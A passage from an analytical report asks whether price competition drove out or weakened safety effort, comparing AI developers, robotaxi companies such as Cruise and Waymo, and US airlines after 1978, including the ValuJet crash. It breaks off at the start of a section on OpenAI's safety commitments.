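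Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must register it with the internet regulator and pass a safety assessment. These rules date from August 2023, and a 2024 technical standard specifies the tests. The developer prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including banned political content, discrimination and the leaking of business secrets. At least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The standard also limits harmful material in the training data.

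Every public chatbot has to meet these requirements, so a developer cannot gain an advantage by skipping them, even in a price war. But they are a heavier burden for small companies. If registration and testing cost 20 million yuan a year, they would take 4% of StepFun's 2025 revenue and a negligible share of ByteDance's. A fixed cost like this can help push out small companies, whether or not they are careful about safety.

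The tests mainly cover what a chatbot says. They do not measure whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or whether its developer could keep control of a much more capable version. They cover the service that the company runs, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. Work on these problems is largely voluntary, so developers could cut it during a price war.

Chinese developers probably had little voluntary safety work to cut when the price war began in May 2024. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all did poorly in the Future of Life Institute's index, although all three have to meet the Chinese requirements. ChinaTalk notes that DeepSeek's mission statement does not mention safety. It also found that the dangers of highly capable AI never came up in leaked minutes of Liang's four-hour meeting with investors in July 2026. Fierce competition may be one reason why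 Chinese developers do so little voluntary safety work, but nobody has records from before the price war that would show whether they used to do more.

### Three American start-ups and their new employers

The American start-ups withdrew through an unusual kind of deal, in which a large technology company hired a start-up's leaders and paid to license its technology. The investors got money back without a formal takeover, and the start-up carried on under new management.

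Inflection, which made a friendly chatbot called Pi, had raised about $1.5 billion and was assembling a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia chips, one of the largest of its time. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its roughly 70 staff, and agreed to pay about $650 million, mainly for a licence. The rest of Inflection turned to building AI systems for businesses. Britain's competition authority cleared the deal, partly because Pi had very few users and had struggled to keep them.

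Adept, which had raised $415 million, was building a model that could operate ordinary software for workers. Amazon hired its founders and part of its team in June 2024. Adept said that training its own general models would have meant focusing much of its attention on raising money.

Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August. Character.AI let its millions of users talk to invented characters, but it had raised only about $190 million. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion and rehired Character.AI's two founders, who had left Google in 2021. Character.AI said other developers' models had become good enough to use alongside its own, so it could concentrate on its product.

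All three withdrew about two years before OpenAI and Anthropic began their price war. Their immediate problem was the cost of training, although falling prices would have made that cost harder to recover. Large companies have since made the same kind of deal with start-ups further from the frontier. In July 2025, for example, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which made a coding tool, and to hire its leaders.

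xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found a different way to stay funded. It had raised more than $40 billion in shares and debt, and was reportedly burning about $1 billion a month in 2025. In February 2026 Musk merged it into SpaceX, his rocket company, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. He said the merger would help them build data centres in space. It also gave xAI a parent with other sources of revenue.

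xAI has not left the market. Gul still lists it with OpenAI and Anthropic among the American companies that began as model makers, though he places the contest at the frontier among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The company had spent very little on safety, as far as outsiders could tell, and this did not make it self-supporting.

### The withdrawals side by side

The table lists the five companies that withdrew, along with xAI. 01.AI has not published how much it raised in total.

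| Company | Money raised | Date and form of withdrawal | Stated reason | Known safety effort before | Known safety effort after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | $1.5 billion | March 2024, Microsoft hired most staff and licensed its models | To serve businesses | Signed a White House safety pledge in 2023 | Signed the Seoul safety commitments in May 2024 |
| Adept | $0.4 billion | June 2024, Amazon hired its founders and licensed its technology | Fundraising for models would distract from its product | Little on record | Little on record |
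| Character.AI | $0.2 billion | August 2024, Google hired its founders and licensed its technology | Other developers' models were good enough | Content filters | More safety staff, limits on teenagers' use |
| 01.AI | Valued above $1 billion in 2023 | January 2025, stopped training very large models | Only giants could afford it | Compulsory Chinese tests | Compulsory Chinese tests |
| Baichuan | $0.7 billion | 2025, moved to medical AI | Too many projects at once | Compulsory Chinese tests | Compulsory Chinese tests |
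| xAI | More than $40 billion | February 2026, merged with SpaceX but still trains models | Data centres in space | Published a risk policy in 2025 | No evidence of a meaningful safety team |

### Did the more careful companies leave?

If spending on safety makes companies less likely to survive in this market, we would expect those that left to have spent more on it than those that stayed. None of them has published a safety budget, so any test has to use a poor substitute for spending figures.

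One proxy is whether a company had signed a government-organised safety pledge by the end of May 2024. Of the five companies that stopped competing, only Inflection had. Of eight comparable companies that kept competing, four had (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Zhipu) and four had not (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun). Signing was therefore more common among the companies that kept competing, the opposite of what we would expect if competition drove out companies that pay for safety.

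The difference means little. Five of the thirteen companies had signed, and if signing were unrelated to leaving, there would still be a 32% chance that at most one of the five that left had signed. Signing is also weak evidence of spending on safety, since xAI signed too.

The table omits most of the relevant companies. Lim cites a state media count of more than 200 large language models in China in May 2024. Most of their makers never became well known, and many may have given up without announcing it. The table would also omit any start-up that put safety first and never found investors.

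A better test, suggested earlier, is to subtract each company's safety costs. At about $30,000 each, Inflection's 22,000 chips would have cost around $660 million. If ten of its 70 staff had worked only on safety, at a generous $1 million each, they would have cost $10 million a year, less than 2% of the price of the chips. Cutting that spending would not have given Inflection more users or paid for its next cluster. Adept and 01.AI both cited the expense of training, and Character.AI cited the availability of other models, so their explanations also suggest that safety costs were not the reason they stopped competing.

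The obvious alternative to selection is therefore that these companies lacked money and computing power, but funding totals can overstate the difference between companies that withdrew and those that stayed. StepFun's roughly $3 billion in 2026 is far more than the $0.7 billion that Baichuan raised, but StepFun received most of it after Baichuan had turned to medicine, partly because StepFun was still competing. A fair comparison would use each company's funds on the day that one of them withdrew. At the end of 2024, the gap between these two was much smaller, and the founders' choices may have mattered as much as money.

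Still, a lack of money is a much stronger explanation than safety costs for why these start-ups stopped competing. A company that needs a billion dollars for its next model can be short by several hundred million, while these start-ups almost certainly spent tens of millions at most on safety.

### Where the safety staff went

Little is known about separate safety teams at these start-ups. The companies were small, so the people who trained the models probably did much of the safety work too. When those people moved, their new employers decided how much of that work continued. Inflection's staff went to Microsoft, where Suleyman now leads a team that aims to build highly capable AI and says it will keep that AI under human control. Adept's researchers joined Amazon's work on general AI, and the people who trained 01.AI's models went to the company's joint laboratory with Alibaba. None of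 these employers has reported whether the newcomers spend a larger or smaller share of their time on safety than before.

Character.AI is the only one of these companies with a clear change in safety effort on record, and that effort grew after it stopped competing at the frontier. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The company announced that it had hired a head of trust and safety and more safety engineers, and it later built a more restrictive model for teenagers. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which affected just under a tenth of its users by its own count. It did so under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, when it no longer had to pay to compete at the frontier.

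## Robotaxis: which companies survived and what safety had to do with it

Companies that make robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, have been losing money for more than a decade. As in the market for language models, a few companies spend billions on AI before they know whether it will be profitable. There have also been serious accidents, and several companies have left the market, so we can ask whether those that left were the careful ones.

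### Who left and who stayed

Uber was the first large company to give up. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone, and Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. A year later Toyota, Denso and SoftBank still agreed to put $1 billion into the self-driving unit. The unit was losing about $500 million a year when the pandemic cut demand for Uber's rides. In December 2020 Uber handed it to Aurora, another developer, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

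Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed with about $3.6 billion, closed in October 2022 after failing to attract new investors. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and said profitable driverless cars on a large scale were still a long way off. General Motors' (GM) Cruise lost far more. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* puts its operating losses since 2016 at over $10 billion, on revenue of less than $500 million.

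| Company | Main backers | Serious accident | Exit | Time from accident to exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving unit | Uber | Pedestrian killed, March 2018 | Sold, December 2020 | 33 months |
| Argo AI | Ford, Volkswagen | None comparable | Closed, October 2022 | – |
| Cruise | GM | Pedestrian dragged, October 2023 | Funding ended, December 2024 | 14 months |

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest American survivor. It was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Tesla has about 1,000 robotaxis. Amazon's Zoox has carried public passengers in Las Vegas since September 2025. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week by late 2025, and two smaller operators, Pony.ai and WeRide, have sold shares on the stock market.

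Uber kept some robotaxi business after leaving the competition, whereas a firm that leaves the simplest war of attrition earns nothing. EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026) reports that Uber's app is the only way to book a Waymo in Austin and Atlanta.

### Cruise's expansion and crash

GM wanted Cruise to bring in $1 billion a year by 2025, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. So Cruise expanded quickly, setting up services in Phoenix and Austin in 90 days and aiming to reach ten cities by the end of 2023 (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025, *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale*). In August 2023 one of its cars collided with a fire truck that had its siren and lights on. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, asked Cruise to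 halve its fleet (InsideEVs). Craig Glidden, who became Cruise's president that November, later admitted that Cruise "was really moving fast and other competitors were not" (interview reprinted in The Star, 2024).

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but still hit her. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop, so it drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the cause, reported these findings. Luu, in notes on the wider investigation, adds that the car could have driven up to 100 feet and stopped sooner only because it detected a fault in a wheel sensor.

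By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged her. Cruise's leaders decided not to correct a press statement that left this out. Its staff met several government agencies that day and planned to show a video of the crash instead of describing it, but the connection was poor in three of the meetings. The officials there probably never saw the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. Cruise also left it out of its written report to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, and out of a second report ten days after the crash. Luu's notes also record that safety and engineering staff asked the day after the crash whether to ground the fleet, and that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer refused.

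Accounts disagree on whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Parker and colleagues write that Cruise first gave state regulators an edited video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to show the full video and that the evidence did not establish that they intended to mislead. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. But it did not interview the regulators, and Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

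Twenty-two days after the crash, on October 24, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise then grounded its whole fleet of nearly 1,000 cars, according to LAist. Vogt resigned in November, and the company laid off almost a quarter of its staff.

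Cruise's fines were tiny compared with its losses. It paid $1.5 million under an agreement with NHTSA and $500,000 to settle the criminal charge. Quartz's *General Motors Company (GM) reports earnings* puts Cruise's 2023 loss at $2.7 billion, so together the two fines equalled about six and a half hours of losses. Losing the permits harmed Cruise much more, because it could no longer run the service that was supposed to pay back GM's investment.

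### Why General Motors stopped paying

GM kept funding Cruise after the crash. In December 2023 it said it remained committed to the company (Michigan Public, 2023), and it paid for another year of work. GM ended the funding on December 10, 2024, citing an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand (GM, 2024). It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told analysts that building up and running a robotaxi business would take "quite a bit of capital" (RetailWire, *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans*, 2024).

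GM could have afforded to continue. GM (2025) reported adjusted earnings of $14.9 billion before interest and tax for 2024, after counting Cruise's loss of $1.7 billion:

Cruise's loss ÷ GM's earnings without Cruise = 1.7/(14.9 + 1.7) ≈ 10%

The crash did not cause most of Cruise's losses. Cruise lost $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, before the crash, and it lost less in 2024 because it had cut back. Without the crash, GM would still have owned a business that lost billions and needed more money to grow.

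The crash did strengthen GM's other reason, competition. While Cruise was rebuilding, Waymo grew to over 150,000 paid rides a week, so part of the competition GM complained about came from Cruise's lost year. GM might well have funded Cruise for longer if it had kept its permits and stayed level with Waymo. The crash probably made GM stop sooner, but it is hard to say how much sooner.

Cruise also had nobody but GM to ask for money. Its previous chief executive, Dan Ammann, had reportedly wanted to take it public or separate it from GM, and Barra fired him in December 2021. A listed Cruise could have asked other investors for money, although Argo's failure to find new investors suggests they might have refused.

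### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has a reputation as the more careful company, and it has good evidence that its cars are safe. It compares its cars' crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

Waymo counts the crashes it must report to NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records and adjusts the rates to reflect where in each city its cars drive most. The table gives approximate totals, calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

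| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The first row is based on only three crashes, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it. A standard 95% range for the underlying number is about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85% below the human figure.

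Police never hear about many minor injuries, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are missing from the records and raises the human rate to match. This adjustment favours Waymo. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for the other two types of crash.

Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, with no passenger who could be injured. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. This probably makes the injury figures look somewhat better than they should. But airbag crashes fell by just as much as injuries did, and Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

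The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Research with the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo with recent human-driven models and found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. Waymo has no similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

The comparison cannot show whether Waymo reduces deaths. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles per road death, so the national rate would predict only three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. The comparison also leaves out freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised a similar concern about the cars driving only on city streets that Waymo has already mapped.

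The gap for freeways matters because Waymo has had trouble on them. It stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into a closed section of US 101, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways on November 11, calling the cars an imminent hazard (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, but it still gives over half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

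Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the latest incidents on US 101, so its offence was less serious than Cruise's. But it kept making mistakes after recalling 3,871 vehicles, which suggests that it does not always put caution ahead of growth.

### Fares and Tesla's cheaper cars

Robotaxi companies have not had a price war like the one between AI developers. Around the end of 2025, the price comparison company Obi found that an average ride in the San Francisco area cost about $20 with Waymo, $17 with Uber, $15 with Lyft and $8 with Tesla. Waymo could therefore charge more than human drivers. Some riders may have been paying for safety, but others may have wanted privacy or a ride in a car with no driver. Tesla's low fare is weak evidence of what driverless rides cost, because its cars there still had a person behind the wheel.

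Tesla's design is cheaper because its robotaxis rely on cameras, while Waymo also uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that cameras should be enough because people drive by sight, and that conflicting readings from several kinds of sensor make a car less safe. The argument for extra sensors is that one can catch what another misses, for example when sunlight blinds a camera.

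An example with invented costs shows how much this choice might affect fares. Suppose the extra equipment adds $40,000 to a car that lasts 250,000 miles and carries passengers for half of them:

$40,000 ÷ 125,000 paid miles = 32 cents per paid mile

That adds $1.60 to a five-mile ride, or 8% of a $20 fare. Equipment costing $10,000 would add only 40 cents. Waymo has been reducing this part of its safety tax, much as Anthropic did with its filters. Its latest system has 13 cameras and 4 lidars, down from 29 and 5. The new system runs in the Ojai, a cheaper car, and Waymo had about 300 of them in service by August, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

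It is too early to know whether Tesla's savings make its cars more dangerous. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of them happened on driverless trips, at about 5 miles an hour or less, and that the two with injuries happened in faster tests with a driver. These crashes cannot be compared with Waymo's crash rate without the number of miles the Cybercabs drove.

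In a critical newsletter article, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) finds that crashes of Tesla's robotaxis have risen faster than their mileage. NHTSA is also considering whether to investigate a complaint that the robotaxis speed in school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The fatal crashes in Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) involved ordinary Teslas using driver-assistance systems, which leave a human responsible for the driving, rather than robotaxis.

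### Safety or a rich parent

Uber and Cruise both left the robotaxi business after terrible accidents, while Waymo has had nothing comparable and stayed. But safety may not be what decided which companies survived, since Argo closed without a comparable crash and Uber's investors put in $1 billion after its accident.

Money explains all three exits better, but having a rich parent company did not guarantee survival. Ford, Volkswagen and GM were all profitable and could have kept funding their projects. Calling them "unwilling" explains little if the only evidence is that they stopped. A fairer test would use figures from before each exit, such as how much of the parent's profit the project consumed.

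On that measure, Alphabet was in a much better position than GM. In 2024, the group of businesses that includes Waymo lost $4.4 billion, about 4% of what Alphabet would have earned without it. The equivalent figure for Cruise and GM was 10%, even after deep cuts. Waymo has also raised about $27 billion since 2020 from Alphabet and outside investors, including $16 billion in February 2026. GM invested over $10 billion in Cruise in total, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024).

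Profits don't explain every survivor. Tesla earned $7.1 billion in 2024, not much more than GM's $6.0 billion, and Pony.ai has no rich parent. Shareholders in Tesla and Pony.ai bought in largely because they expect robotaxis to succeed, whereas GM's mostly wanted a profitable carmaker. Tesla's share price would probably fall sharply if it dropped the project. How long a company lasts therefore seems to depend on what its backers expect to win as well as how much they can spend, as the war-of-attrition models predict.

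A safety failure can still change the outcome by making the prize look smaller or further away. Cruise would probably have gained from being more careful. Suppose a six-month delay would have cost it half its 2023 loss, or $1.35 billion. Investors had valued Cruise at $30 billion in 2021. At that value, the delay would have been worthwhile if it had lowered the chance of losing the whole business by more than

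$1.35 billion ÷ $30 billion = 4.5 percentage points

This is a low standard for a company that regulators had already told to halve its fleet. Nothing in this history suggests that safety spending drove a company out of the market. In the clearest contest, between Cruise and Waymo, Cruise expanded more recklessly and left the market. But Waymo also had a richer parent company, so its survival doesn't show that caution paid for itself.

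### Why language models may be different

Cruise suffered in the market because everyone could see who was responsible. The crash happened on a city street, the car belonged to a known company, and its cameras recorded the crash. By contrast, when a criminal uses a language model to write a convincing fraudulent letter, the victim usually can't tell which developer made the model, or whether the criminal used one at all. A careless developer may therefore keep its customers and reputation, and the harm may instead reduce trust in every developer.

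California could also take Cruise off the road within weeks because driverless cars need a permit. Outside China, developers can mostly release a language model without a permit. The US government did order Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, but not through a regular permit system. Courts may make a developer pay for harm later, but only if somebody can connect the harm to its model.

Much of a robotaxi company's safety spending protects its own customers, because they ride in its cars, whereas more of an AI developer's safety spending protects people who aren't its customers.

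Robotaxi accidents also happen one at a time. When Waymo's cars drove into construction zones in May, the company and regulators had a chance to learn from it before anyone died. A developer that lost control of a very capable model might not get a chance to learn from the mistake.

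## US airlines after 1978: did price competition reduce safety?

US airlines offer a much better test than robotaxi companies of whether losing money makes a company less safe. Airlines began to compete hard on price after 1978, many failed, and the government recorded their profits and accidents for decades. Robotaxi companies are too few, and their serious crashes too rare, to measure the effect.

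Until 1978 a federal board set fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. Congress then left both to the airlines. New companies entered with low fares. Braniff, Eastern and Pan Am eventually went out of business, and many others merged. Federal safety rules stayed in place, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept enforcing them, at first with fewer people. In 1987 GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FAA had cut its inspection force while the number of airlines and aircraft grew.

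Many people expected safety to suffer. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* quotes the lawyer Paul Stephen Dempsey, who wrote in 1990 that intense price competition had had "a deleterious effect upon carrier safety".

### What happened when profits fell

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) compared the profits and accidents of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. An accident was any event that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged an aircraft. The average airline had 1.35 accidents a year, and most of these accidents killed nobody. Rose measured profit by the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. She used the previous year because an accident is expensive and could itself reduce that year's profit.

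The basic model is

expected accidents = departures × e^(−0.97 × last year's margin + other factors)

After accounting for other factors, including the length of its flights, its experience, and the year, an airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 15% fewer accidents to slightly more.

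The link between profitability and safety became stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with its own average over the years. So it does not arise merely because good managers make some airlines both profitable and careful. This is the best evidence of adaptation in any of the industries considered so far, because it follows the same firms through good years and bad. It provides little evidence about selection. Eleven of the 35 airlines left the industry before 1986, mostly through mergers, but Rose did not test whether the safer ones were more likely to leave.

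An airline would find it almost impossible to notice an effect of this size in its own operations. Suppose an airline has 200,000 flights a year and a price war cuts its margin by five percentage points. By Rose's estimate, its accident rate would rise by about 5%, which is one extra accident in 30 years.

### Why smaller airlines were more affected

The link between profit margins and accidents was strongest among airlines with fewer than 75,000 flights a year. For them, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 2% to 3% fewer accidents, while the six largest airlines showed no clear link. Accidents are so rare that this difference could be due to chance, so Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident. The FAA recorded 87 incidents per million departures.

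In the incident data for 1981 to 1986, the link between profit margin and reported incidents differed between large and small airlines by more than chance would explain. An extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2% to 3% fewer at medium-sized ones. The largest airlines reported more incidents in their more profitable years. These figures depend on what airlines choose to report. If airlines in financial trouble report less, as seems likely, the true link at small airlines is even stronger than the measured one.

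Rose suggests that large airlines can raise money more easily in bad years, and that the FAA may watch them more closely. An increase in risk is also easier to detect at a large airline. At 3.4 accidents per million departures, an airline with 500,000 flights a year expects an accident about every seven months, so a doubling of its risk would soon show. An airline with 50,000 flights a year expects one about every six years, so its risk could double without anybody noticing for a long time.

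### Later studies

Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, repeated the analysis with later data and again found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially among the smaller regional airlines. Savage reports in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that their study covered 12 major and 18 regional airlines from 1980 to 2002, and that the result for the major airlines alone was not statistically significant.

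Savage also describes a study of 120 Canadian airlines that partly contradicts Rose. Georges Dionne and colleagues found that among smaller airlines, the more profitable ones had more accidents. But small airlines that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents, and small airlines that owed more than they owned had worse safety records. Operating margin may be a poor measure of financial health, since an airline can raise its margin for a while by skimping on maintenance.

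Peter Madsen studied 133 US airlines and 915 accidents from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely at airlines very close to their profit targets, according to BYU, his university. The chance of an accident was 7% lower for every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its target, so risk did not rise or fall steadily with profit. Madsen thinks people take risks, often without realising it, to meet a goal that is within reach. If he is right, a company about to break even may need more watching than one with no chance of doing so.

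New airlines were a particular worry. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) used data from 1990 to 1994 to compare airlines in their first five years with established ones. "Commuter" airlines fly small aircraft, generally with 30 seats or fewer.

| Type of airline | Accidents per 100,000 departures | Incidents per 100,000 departures |
|---|---|---|
| New, large aircraft | 1.35 | 11.5 |
| Established, large aircraft | 0.30 | 5.1 |
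| New commuter | 0.48 | 7.6 |
| Established commuter | 0.46 | 5.8 |

The first accident figure is high, but it is based on only about four accidents, compared with one expected at the established airlines' rate. The incident figures include more events and also show new airlines doing worse, though more than half of them had no incidents. FAA officials suggested that some new airlines had added aircraft faster than they could train staff and maintain the fleet. This does not seem to be a problem for every generation of new airlines, since Savage reports that those of the early 1980s were not noticeably less safe than established ones.

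### ValuJet

ValuJet began flying from Atlanta in October 1993 with two old DC-9s and had 52 aircraft by May 1996. Aviation Strategy's *AirTran* (1999) puts its costs at under 7 cents for each seat flown one mile, the lowest in the industry, and its 1995 profit at $67.8 million. That profit suggests ValuJet did not need to cut spending on safety to survive.

ValuJet kept its costs low partly by hiring other companies to do its heavy maintenance. One of them, SabreTech in Miami, overhauled three aircraft for ValuJet in early 1996. The NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), the official report on the crash that followed, records that 587 people worked on the aircraft and that three quarters of them were temporary staff from outside agencies.

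The job included replacing oxygen generators, canisters that produce oxygen for passengers' masks by a chemical reaction that gives off great heat. Workers removed the old ones without fitting safety caps, although the paperwork recorded the caps as fitted. SabreTech then packed the canisters badly, labelled them wrongly and handed them to ValuJet, which loaded them onto Flight 592 on May 11, 1996. At least one went off and started a fire in the cargo hold. The plane crashed in the Everglades about ten minutes after take-off, killing all 110 people on board.

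ValuJet had no authority to carry such cargo, but neither ValuJet nor SabreTech had trained SabreTech's workers to recognise it. ValuJet had three representatives at SabreTech, two of whom were contractors. It had audited the site in February and was still waiting for a written reply to its list of faults. Better supervision would have been cheap, since ten more inspectors at an assumed $100,000 a year each would have cost less than 2% of ValuJet's 1995 profit.

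Like ValuJet, the FAA supervised SabreTech too little. It carried out 1,471 maintenance inspections of ValuJet before the crash, but the inspector responsible for the airline never completed one at SabreTech. He began one in January 1996 but left after a few hours to deal with another problem, and in February he spent only about two hours there during ValuJet's own audit. SabreTech had its own FAA inspector, who was also responsible for 30 other businesses. In February an office at FAA headquarters recommended considering whether ValuJet should have to requalify for its licence, but the local office that supervised the airline did not receive the report until after the crash.

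There had been earlier warnings too. In 1986 GAO reported that many of the airlines the FAA had picked for closer inspection relied heavily on contractors, had recently expanded or changed their operations, or had financial or other corporate problems. The FAA also knew that oxygen generators had started five earlier fires. In 1988 the NTSB had recommended fire protection for cargo holds like ValuJet's. According to the Los Angeles Times (1997), the NTSB later concluded that with such protection Flight 592 "would likely not have crashed".

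ValuJet stopped flying on June 18 under an agreement with the FAA, and resumed on September 30 with a much smaller fleet. It lost $41.5 million that year, though Delta's lower fares had begun to reduce its margins before the shutdown. By 1997 its costs had risen to 9.4 cents per seat-mile, partly because the FAA had made it improve its maintenance and partly because it had fewer aircraft.

ValuJet survived because it had $254 million in cash just before the crash. Its cash then fell by an average of about $7 million a month, to $43 million by September 1998. At that rate, $100 million would have lasted about 14 months. In 1997 it bought a smaller airline, AirTran Airways, for $62 million and took its name. Four years later, the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that only Southwest had a higher profit margin and that AirTran still outsourced its maintenance. The careless low-cost airline stayed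 in the market, and its basic strategy succeeded once it was better supervised.

### How flying could still become safer

Low profits seem to have made some airlines less safe, yet flying became much safer over the same decades. Rose estimates that between 1957 and 1986 the accident rate fell by about 7% a year, after allowing for profits and other differences between airlines. A margin 7.6 points lower therefore raised an airline's accident rate by about as much as one year of general progress reduced it. If that progress had continued steadily from 1978 to 1986 and every airline's margin had been 7.6 points lower, the accident rate would have fallen by 39% instead of 43%.

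Rose found no increase in risk after deregulation, but later figures are less encouraging. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1999) describes the accident rate as roughly constant over the previous two decades, and Raghavan and Rhoades find that accidents per departure had risen since 1978. Much of the long-term decline in accidents therefore probably came before deregulation. These counts include minor events, such as a baggage cart hitting a parked plane, so they are less useful for judging the risk of death. For 2000 to 2007, Savage cites an estimate that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight with an airline from a rich country was about 1 in 14 million. Nobody knows whether that risk would have been even lower if the government had kept setting fares.

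Competition did not push safety down much further because airlines can cut it only within limits. Part of the limit comes from their own interest. In Savage's model, an airline weighs the cost of prevention against the expected cost of a crash. Suppose a safeguard costs $300 per flight and prevents one crash in every million flights, and that a crash costs the airline $500 million:

value of the safeguard = $500 million ÷ 1 million flights = $500 per flight

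A financially healthy airline buys the safeguard. An airline close to bankruptcy, with only $100 million left to lose, gains just $100 per flight from it and would rather take the risk. If the FAA requires the safeguard, though, the weak airline must pay for it too. Insurers can add to the pressure by charging careless airlines more.

Passengers also limit how unsafe an airline can be, but only loosely. Savage cites research in which an airline lost only 10% to 15% of one month's bookings after a crash, although passengers seem to avoid airlines with a notorious record. They can rarely tell a very safe airline from an ordinary one, so an airline that spends far more on safety than its rivals cannot charge much extra for it. Most airlines therefore stay within a narrow range of safety. Financial pressure can move an airline down within that range, and the airline can fall below the legal minimum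 where inspectors do not look, as ValuJet did at its maintenance contractor, SabreTech.

### What AI developers lack

Rose could measure a 7% change in safety because everyone used the same definition of an accident and counted departures the same way. AI developers have no shared measure. One might count every successful attempt to get dangerous instructions out of its model, while another might count only those that led to harm. As with airline incidents, the more honest company could look worse. If a price war made AI developers 7% less safe, nobody could detect the change from existing data.

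AI also has no regulator as experienced as the FAA, which had about 2,500 inspectors by 1996 and still missed the safety failures at SabreTech. AI developers therefore face a weaker limit on cutting safety than airlines do, at least until governments enforce minimum rules for them.

The warning that airlines get from minor accidents may be the hardest thing for AI developers to replace. Rose counted fatal and non-fatal accidents together because both probably have the same causes, so an airline with many minor accidents deserves attention before it has a major one. Chatbots make small mistakes constantly, but wrong legal advice from a chatbot is weak evidence of whether its developer could keep control of a much more capable model. A developer short of money could weaken its protection against a disaster while its everyday error rate kept falling.

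## Safety promises that depend on what rivals do

US airlines could not legally cut safety below the FAA's minimum, but the leading AI developers outside China write most of their own safety rules and can change them. Several have changed theirs since 2023, and comparing the old and new versions shows whether companies that stayed in the market weakened their promises and whether they blamed competition. This is a fairly direct check on adaptation, though promises are only a rough guide to spending because a company can do more or less than it promised.

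### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

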